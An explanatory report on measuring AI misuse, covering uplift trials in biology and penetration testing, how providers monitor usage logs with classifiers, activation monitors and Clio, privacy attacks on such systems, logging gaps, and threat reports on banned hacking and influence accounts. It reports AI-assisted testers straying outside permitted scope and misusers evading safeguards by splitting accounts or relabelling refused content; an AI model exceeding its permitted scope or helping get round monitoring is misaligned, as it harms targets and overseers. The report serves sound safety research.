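The models look more helpful on parts of the work. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses far more of the data.

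Models of about the same age helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports a trial with eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some allowing up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

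One explanation for the gap between results on paper and results in the lab is tacit knowledge, the manual skill gained through practice. This fits the finding that both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, for example about which materials to use, and that models from 2026 advise more accurately. If bad advice caused many of the failures, a repeat with current models could turn out differently even if beginners' manual skill is no better.

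### Breaking into a network

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and gave a language model to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Pairing helps keep the two groups similar in experience, which random assignment alone might not do in a small trial. Each person spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of the network. Those with AI used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The others could not use any language model.

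The people with the model found more valid weaknesses and reached more machines, although the highest individual score came from someone without it. Those with the model also strayed onto targets outside the permitted scope much more often. A professional tester would count that as a fault, but a criminal would not, because criminals aren't bound by a permitted scope.

Yu and colleagues also let the same agent attack the network by itself, and it failed to get a foothold on any internal machine. More of the people who worked with it did get results on those machines. In Zhang's biology trial, the model often did worse with a person than alone, while here people got further with the agent than it got by itself. An auditor who tests only the model could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a person would do with it.

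### Trials run by developers

Few developers had published trials of this kind by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports uplift of 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.

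A plan with 60 marks out of 100 scores 2.4 times as high as a plan with 25, but both fail if they leave out an essential step, so a ratio of marks is not a ratio of successful attacks.

Anthropic has since published more trials in its system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. It reported two for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and two more for Claude Mythos 5 in June. All four used helpful-only versions of the models.

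| Model and task | People with the model | Comparison group | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: write a protocol for a difficult virus | 12 PhD-level biologists | 6 with internet only; 10 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6; significantly better than internet only |
| Mythos Preview: plan a biological catastrophe | 10 PhD-level biologists | None described | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
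| Mythos 5: plan an attack with a new chemical agent | 7 PhD chemists | 3 with internet only | "Significant uplift", without scores |
| Mythos 5: plan a biological catastrophe | 5 teams of three | None described | Teams reported moderate to high uplift; every plan had critical gaps |

The virus protocol could contain up to 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The model improved the scores, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The comparisons between models are also uncertain. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6. This may be because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, or it may be chance.

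A trial comparing seven chemists who had the model with three who didn't is very small, but it could still produce a convincing result. If the model had been assigned at random and made no difference, the three chemists without it would have only a 1 in 120 chance of taking the bottom three places. Without the scores, a reader can't tell whether that happened or how large the gap between the groups was.

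The trials with no comparison group rely on the judgement of participants and graders, and participants can be poor judges of how much AI helps them. During Active Site's trial, the people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that theirs did.

The baseline a company chooses also matters. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. That comparison shows how much AI has added in total since 2023. A regulator deciding on one new model would also want to know how much it adds to the models people can already get, including open-weight ones.

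Anthropic also changed its threshold for the most serious weapons. In April, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" a capable team, and Anthropic conceded that, read literally, many models already did. By June, it was whether a model could functionally substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The new wording is closer to what Anthropic says it had meant all along, but the change matters to anyone comparing the two verdicts.

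Anthropic now says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, it relied heavily on experts who tried the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside commentary on this assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but objects that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts.

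### From volunteers to threat actors

Trials differ from real attacks in ways that push the results in both directions. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and left out the work of obtaining materials, which made the job easier than a real attacker's. But its participants worked four hours a day and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. Most were undergraduates, paid by the hour. An attacker might have years, a trained accomplice and a strong reason to carry on after failing.

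Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. The average result of 153 volunteers doesn't rule out a determined person like him, though his case doesn't show how many others could do the same.

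*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because models will make experts dangerous first. Experts start with a higher chance of success, so even a modest relative increase can be a large absolute one. But there are far more novices than experts, so a regulator would want trials of both.

The tasks are also stand-ins, because no responsible trial can ask people to make a weapon. A beginner who produces a harmless virus has shown some of the skills needed, but not a willingness to cause harm. Writing a plan is even further from making a weapon. Anthropic says there would be a significant gap between writing even a perfect virus protocol and carrying it out.

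Trials with people are also slow. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the trial's organisers, acknowledges that long trials don't fit commercial release schedules. It suggests running a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, to check whether benchmarks still predict what people can do.

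Even so, no other method isolates the model's contribution. Benchmarks test the model without a person, and usage logs contain no comparison. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) judges uplift in real cases by speed, scale and depth, but it has no control group. Forecasts are a poor substitute for a trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biology experts and people with strong forecasting records before Active Site's results were known. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of participants to succeed without models and 27% with them.

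But a trial isolates a model's contribution only for the people, tasks and models in that trial. According to the GovAI essay, nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effects outside them.

Developers can add safeguards before they have proof that a model provides uplift. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Under a rule like that, a wide confidence interval is a reason for caution, whereas a developer that required proof of uplift would not add safeguards based on the same result.

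### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check much of Active Site's analysis because it registered the design in advance and published its statistical plan and code. It does not list the participants' conversations, where Rodriguez and colleagues found the wrong advice, among the public materials. An advisory board considered the risks of publication before approving it. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, had a representative on the board. The funders had no authority over the trial's design.

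Anthropic publishes less about its own trials. Its system cards give group sizes and some averages, but not the plans people wrote or the full list of critical errors. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold these, since a list of the 18 mistakes that ruin a virus protocol would help anyone trying to write one. But without the list, outsiders can't judge whether the graders were too strict or too lenient, or repeat the trial on another company's model. Anthropic's separate risk reports also contain redactions.

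*Review of the CB risk determination* found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check the non-public evidence on chemical and biological risks for Mythos 5.1, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to study other risks. The commentary recommends that an independent assessor be allowed to see all the non-public data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

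## Usage logs: how providers look for misuse and what they miss

Trials show only what volunteers do with a model, so finding out what real users do requires examining the provider's usage logs, which contain users' requests, the model's replies and account details. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, reports that people were already sending AI assistants millions of messages a day that year. Staff could not read them all, so software does most of the searching and people read only a small part of what it flags.

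### From a request to a ban

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to help write ransomware. A classifier, a program trained to tell harmful text from harmless, scores the request and may also score the reply. If a score is high enough, the system can block the exchange, flag it for review, or both.

Checking takes more computing when the model works as an agent and takes many steps by itself, because a second language model has to read every step. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking detector that needs less computing, a small network that reads the main model's activations as the model works instead of reading the text. In a test, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. With one extra graphics processor, the detector reduced the service's output by only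 0.6%.

Providers can also detect images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known images. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 12,614 reports based on hash matching and 2,018 based on a classifier that looks for images without a known hash. Most misuse, such as a newly written scam email, has no known hash to match, so providers have to rely on classifiers to detect it.

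The provider can then check what else the account's owner has asked for and whether other accounts are doing the same thing. If the pattern looks serious, a person investigates. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that also takes leads from partners and public sources. The team works out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. It bans the accounts involved and uses what it learned to improve the classifiers. In one case, Anthropic (2025) banned an account whose owner seemed unable to build working malware without Claude. The company also alerted its partners and added new ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware.

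Banned users can appeal. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly 3% of the number of appeals. This figure doesn't show what share of bans were mistakes, because some people with a good case never appeal and reviewers can uphold wrong decisions.

### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even a very accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. This is called the base-rate problem. If 10 of a million conversations are harmful, a detector that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 10 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

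| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

The detector produces about 10,000 flags, and only about 10 are correct. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need more than 800 hours to find those 10 conversations.

Real detectors can be less accurate than this. Alfano and colleagues set theirs to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. At that rate, the same million conversations would produce up to 50,000 false flags for nine true ones. The comparison is rough, because they measured detection on short passages and false alarms on whole sessions. Hacking attempts may also be much more common than 1 in 100,000 in the programming sessions this kind of detector is used on.

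A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the 10,000 false flags to 100 and keep nearly all the true ones, provided its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. But detectors often err on the same inputs. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged advice on résumés, ordinary programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A second detector trained on similar examples might well flag these too.

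Looking at whole accounts helps for a similar reason. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to a threat actor whose conversations are all harmful. The detector above is 99 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one (99% divided by 1%), so each flag multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by 99. If the account's first conversation is flagged, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 against. If the second is flagged too, they are about 10 to 1 against, and if the third is as well, they are almost 10 to 1 in favour.

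Again, this assumes the mistakes are independent. Someone who plays Dungeons & Dragons every week may be wrongly flagged every week, and so may a security professional. Ten flags of the same kind can therefore be little better evidence than one. Evidence of a different kind, such as a link to an account the provider has already banned, is more useful.

The base-rate problem also makes prevalence hard to measure. An auditor who took the 10,000 flags as a count of misuse would overstate it a thousandfold. Subtracting the expected false flags doesn't work well either. If the detector wrongly flags 0.99% of harmless conversations instead of 1%, the estimate moves by 100 conversations, ten times the number of real cases.

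False negatives are even harder to count. Suppose the detector catches only half of the harmful conversations, leaving five among the roughly 990,000 it did not flag. A reviewer sampling those at random would have to read nearly 200,000 to expect to find one. Providers can instead run known examples of misuse through the detector, but this measures the miss rate only for similar misuse.

### Clio and patterns nobody had thought of

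A classifier is built to detect the kinds of harm its designers had in mind. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic built Clio to find other kinds. It groups conversations by topic and describes each group, so that staff can notice a pattern without knowing what to look for. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio first records several attributes, called facets, of each conversation. A program computes simple ones, such as the number of turns. A language model supplies each of the others by answering a fixed question, such as what task the user wanted done. Clio then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means uses these lists to divide the conversations into a chosen number of clusters.

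Next, a language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary. A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, with narrow topics under broad headings such as writing assistance. Staff can browse the result as a map and colour it by other facets, for example to see which topics have the highest refusal rate.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that describes each conversation has instructions to leave out private information. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that writes the cluster summaries must also leave out private information. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains some. Tamkin and colleagues count as private anything that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people.

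To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial transcripts on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, the transcripts came from a tidy list of categories, and real conversations can move between topics. To test privacy, they ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters.

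Clio also found misuse that no single conversation revealed. One large cluster consisted of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many different accounts. None of the requests broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Clio led staff to other accounts that were reselling access to Claude. A person reviews each case before Anthropic bans anyone because of a cluster.

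Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check the ordinary classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, and looked for clusters where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. Because the comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, it can't reveal harm that both the model and the classifiers miss.

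The minimum number of accounts protects privacy, but it can hide a lone threat actor. If one person spends a month asking how to poison a reservoir and nobody else does, Clio discards the cluster for having too few accounts. Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum and the final privacy check when it uses Clio to enforce its rules, so its own investigators may still find a lone actor whom researchers would miss. Anthropic can also trace these results to individual accounts, and only a small number of staff are allowed to see them.

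Tamkin and colleagues say that even without the minimum, Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. To catch someone who makes only one harmful request, a provider has to rely on classifiers, despite their false positives.

### Letting outsiders study the logs

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company let METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study its logs. Each designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts but never saw a conversation. Anthropic could review their findings for privacy, security, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in what they published.

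None of the three groups set out to study misuse, but their results included some. Anthropic shared most of it and withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each group, for this and other reasons, and told the researchers why. Publishing a working method of getting past the safeguards would be reckless, but an auditor who wanted to know which safeguards fail would need those descriptions.

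The researchers also could not check a cluster against the conversations in it. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users.

Anthropic strongly advises against using these clusters to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. The summary instructions favour clear descriptions of harm, so a cluster can sound worse than most of the conversations in it. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in every one, however trivial. The accuracy tests covered what conversations were about, but not judgements of behaviour.

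Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring prevalence, but these bring back the base-rate problem. An auditor can use the clusters to discover what kinds of misuse exist, but would still need people to read a sample of conversations before estimating how common any of those kinds is.

### Private facts in anonymised logs

A serious objection to searching usage logs is that nearly everyone whose conversations a provider scans has done nothing wrong, and many have told the chatbot things they would not tell a colleague. Even if names are removed before anyone looks, the conversations still contain a great deal of personal information.

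*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages in the original collection contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which people openly stated things like their age, gender or religion, then had an open-weight model guess each person's country, gender and age group from the rest.

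They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases and for which 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. For country and gender, the first 5% of a person's history was nearly enough to reach these scores. Country may have been the easiest to guess partly because of clues left in the text. The filter targeted statements about the writer, so a passing mention of a local city could have survived, and Brazilians who wrote in Portuguese would have been easy to place.

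The model also made systematic errors. It misidentified half of the women as men, and about half of the Pakistanis as people from other countries, often America or Britain. It didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An investigator who used such a model to guess who was behind an account could easily suspect the wrong people.

A person's country and gender reveal much less than their name. *Clio* also protects users better than deleting messages does, because researchers receive only summaries. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that summaries can leak private information too. They ran a local copy of Clio on public conversations mixed with invented medical ones. They simulated an attacker who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the pool, and tried to learn the patient's disease from Clio's summaries.

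When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker could confidently identify the disease in 17% of cases and was right every time. With Alibaba's models, the figure was about 65%. In a related test, Clio's built-in privacy check flagged none of the 163 leaking summaries and gave more than half of them its best score.

Anthropic had commissioned its own test, in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. They worked only from the published data and could not add conversations. Anthropic considers an attack that adds conversations possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, since an outsider would not know when a study was collecting data or what questions it covered. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers and their acquaintances might know, and that auditors should assume a stronger attacker than seems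 practical today.

Their own results partly support Anthropic. With 100,000 conversations in the pool, the attack's success rate with Claude models fell to 2%, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The tests also always included the patient's conversation in the pool, whereas a real study randomly samples from a much larger number of conversations. But 2% of a large group is still many people, and Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

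Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a language model following instructions. It adds enough randomness to an analysis that the result would look much the same with or without any one conversation. Let x and x′ be two collections of conversations that differ by one conversation, M the analysis, and E any set of possible results. The guarantee is

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

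where δ is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means more privacy. Ignoring δ, when ε is 1, including your conversation can make any given result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built Urania, a system similar to Clio but with this guarantee. It adds randomness when forming clusters and when counting their members, and skips any cluster whose randomised count is too small. For each sampled conversation, a language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania also adds noise to the keyword counts, and the model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords.

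Urania's privacy protection makes its picture of usage less informative, with some topics missing. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania at ε = 25. The attacker's confident guesses were right between 15% and 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. At that setting the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, since e^25 is about 72 billion, so the protection came from the noise that happened to be present. A lower ε would protect people better but make the summaries vaguer.

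Differential privacy also mathematically guarantees that a lone threat actor's single request stays hidden. The results must look nearly the same with or without any one conversation, so they can't reveal that one person asked once for help with a weapon. Urania's guarantee covers single conversations, so it is weaker for someone who has many. That might expose a criminal who uses the system often, but just as easily a patient who does.

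So differential privacy is suitable for publishing statistics, but investigators who want to stop a particular person have to read that person's conversations. Users' privacy then depends on controlling who can read which conversations. For its most capable models, Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read conversations retained under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. An auditor could inspect that log, without reading any conversations, to check whether reviewers open only what they should.

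### Use that the logs don't cover

All these methods depend on the provider recording the traffic, and sometimes it doesn't. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap. About 50,000 people working for Anthropic's contractors were using its models to rate and improve them. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the biological weapons classifiers for all of this traffic and stopped the system from recording flags.

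Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It had a model check every message the contractors had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but their review did not cover transcripts the model had missed. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely.

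A provider could not run a search like this on customers under zero data retention, because it discards their prompts and replies after processing them. Many businesses want this because their prompts contain trade secrets or their clients' data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing safety checks for these customers judge each interaction by itself. The provider therefore loses most of the benefit of looking at whole accounts.

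Anthropic's 30-day rule closes part of this gap. By November 2026 it covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Some customers are temporarily exempt for internal business use of the Fable models, but automated checks still run on their traffic.

Both companies are looking for ways to detect patterns without reading customers' data. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, would look for patterns across related interactions and, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, describes technology that could support such systems. Confidential computing processes data in protected hardware that even the machine's operator can't look into, and remote attestation lets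 a customer verify which software is running there.

Tetali lists appeals among the unsolved problems. If a provider bans a customer because of a signal and its staff can't read the conversations behind it, a reviewer has little evidence for judging the appeal. Some banned customers will be innocent, because many flags are false when misuse is rare.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that nobody at Anthropic reads this data, so the customer's own staff must handle the alerts. This could work well for a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, but it would work badly if the customer were a front for criminals, because they would be reviewing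 alerts about their own activity.

Cloud hosts can also hold logs, since Google and Amazon both keep the data that the 30-day rule covers. The studies in Anthropic's pilot excluded business customers, so the published results describe only individual users.

Splitting work over several accounts causes a similar problem within one company. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes a defence that follows a user's activity over time, but acknowledges that this depends on tying the activity to a stable identity. It suggests stricter checks on identity or payment, which would make throwaway accounts harder to set up but would also make it harder for a dissident or an abuse victim to use a chatbot anonymously. Providers can also connect accounts by the similarity of their requests, as in Clio's spam case, but only if the accounts are being used for much the same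 thing.

When someone spreads misuse across several providers, each may see only a few harmless-looking requests. Providers can warn one another, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it shared signs of misuse with other companies' safety teams. But a provider can send a warning only after it notices something suspicious, and a more detailed warning requires the provider to reveal more about its users.

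## Threat reports: what companies publish about misuse they stopped

Outsiders rarely see usage logs, so most of what the public knows about the misuse recorded in them comes from threat reports, in which a provider describes misuse it found and stopped. OpenAI began publishing these reports in early 2024, and Anthropic released three in 2025. The reports are mostly case studies.

### From a flagged account to a published case

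At a public forum held by OpenAI (2026), two of the company's investigators, Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang, explained that their team looks for misuse that the model's refusals and other safeguards have let through. Much of it looks harmless by itself. For example, an American who asks ChatGPT for a post supporting a candidate is doing nothing wrong, but someone working for the Chinese police who wants the same post for a fake American account is running a covert influence operation. Such an operation tries to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it.

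Investigators look at the behaviour around a request, such as the language of the prompts, the hours users work and what they say about themselves. In one case, the users wrote in Chinese during Beijing office hours and asked for posts in the voice of Americans. AI agents now do the first search. Nimmo said that searching for anything loosely similar to a known operation used to produce something like 99% false positives, and that agents now filter out most of them. Zhang can arrive at work to find about five possible cases.

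An investigator then has to consider whether the user is simply an ordinary person with political opinions. Colleagues check the evidence, and the investigator needs internal approval before acting. Investigators drop some cases halfway through because they find that the user hasn't broken any rules.

If the investigation confirms misuse, the company bans the accounts. It also tries to attribute the operation (work out who is behind it) and may share what it has learned. In 2024, OpenAI gave Meta information about a romance-scam centre in Cambodia. Meta took down far more than OpenAI had sent, and shared details that helped OpenAI find other scam centres.

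Companies publish only some of the cases they stop. The host of the forum counted 61 operations in a little over two years of OpenAI's reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, presents the most notable and novel cases from the activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Companies also leave out some details. The OpenAI investigators avoided explaining exactly how they detect operations because that would help people evade detection, but as a result readers can't judge what kinds of operation the company's methods would miss.

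### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a better picture of what misusers usually do than a few striking cases can, because it analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

From the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned that year, Guru and colleagues chose the 832 with enough detail to classify. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. An account that Anthropic banned after one harmful request would probably have left too little to classify, so the sample may lean towards people who used Claude heavily.

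| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools for attacks, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising malicious files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Most attackers used the model to prepare. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (the last row of the table), which means moving through a network after breaking in. The share of attackers who did this may be higher, because others may have used different tools.

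Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines who the user appears to be, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, so that someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still counts as a risk. If such a person scored 90, 90 and 0 out of 100 on three equally weighted components, adding would give an overall score of 60, while multiplying would give 0. A user can therefore have a high score without having carried out a successful attack.

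The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole group. Two other supposed signs of danger, the number of techniques an account used and the user's technical skill, correlated only weakly with the score (0.27 and 0.28).

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, but they say better detection may also have contributed.

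### How better detection can look like growing danger

Better detection alone could produce the whole rise. Suppose a provider has 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk misusers in both periods. In the first period, it catches 10% of each group. In the second, it has become better at finding higher-risk misusers and catches 26% of them, while still catching 10% of the low-risk group.

| | First period | Second period |
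|---|---|---|
| Low-risk accounts in use | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk accounts in use | 500 | 500 |
| Low-risk accounts banned | 100 | 100 |
| Higher-risk accounts banned | 50 | 130 |
| Higher-risk share of bans | 33% | 57% |

The higher-risk share of bans has risen from a third to more than half, even though nothing has changed among the users. This illustration shows only that detection could account for Anthropic's figures.

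The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts among the bans equals their ratio among all misusers, multiplied by how much more likely the provider is to catch a higher-risk account than a low-risk one. In Anthropic's figures, the ratio among the bans rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. For better detection alone to explain that rise, this relative likelihood would have had to grow about 2.5-fold. If it grew only 1.5-fold, better detection would raise the higher-risk share of bans from 33% to about 43%, and the rest of the rise would need another cause.

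Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is closer, because the study doesn't include detection rates. Guru and colleagues point to a change in what people asked for. Requests to list the accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and requests for automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests for tool development fell by 12%. This could mean that more attackers now use Claude inside networks, or that investigators got better at finding those who do.

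These changes in activity are also fairly small. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques hardly changed. In each half, between a third and just over half of the accounts scored medium or higher, so the threshold for medium is probably near the middle of the scores, where a modest shift can move many accounts across it. The score also draws on Anthropic's safety classifiers. If those improved during the year, the same behaviour might have received a higher score later in the year.

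A fairer comparison would apply the same detectors and scoring method to random samples of logs from both periods. Anthropic has used the study's findings to update its classifiers so that they catch more of the highest-risk users. A repeat of the study with the updated classifiers would probably find more of these users even if their number had not changed.

One person can also use many accounts. In a case from Anthropic's September report, one person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. A few such people could noticeably change the totals in a study of 832 accounts.

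### Plans, contracts and reports to the boss

Threat reports are much better evidence of how an operation works than the broadcasts or posts the public sees, because the provider may see the plans, drafts and office paperwork behind them.

One case Anthropic published in September concerns Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner, had shown that Wagner created and funded the station, and the project's tip led Anthropic to the account. The logs also showed how a Russian-speaking user in the capital managed the staff. The user had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also produced a scheme for scoring employees' articles, and recommended whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that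 the scheme gave weight to politics, the user relabelled that part in neutral terms and kept it.

Nobody could have learned this by listening to the radio. The logs also show that the user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would go after them, and that Claude refused. Public evidence can't reveal a plan that failed at that stage.

In another case, Anthropic banned three accounts that it linked to Iranian state propaganda institutions. The users were preparing campaign plans, operating manuals, lists of targets and ministry documents, including plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. They worked in six languages, and their broader plan covered 20. An outside researcher who collected their posts might have found some of the six, but could not have known about the other 14. The attribution also seems firmer than usual, because the users repeatedly named their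 institutions and jobs in conversation, even though they hid their locations from Anthropic's systems. Public sources confirmed some of the roles.

OpenAI found similar material about two operations, which it described in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian one was behind the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, local employees did much of the center's research, apparently without knowing they worked for Russians, so a journalist who interviewed them would have met people doing honest work.

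The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A filter that looked only for propaganda would have missed most of this activity. The reports shed light on campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

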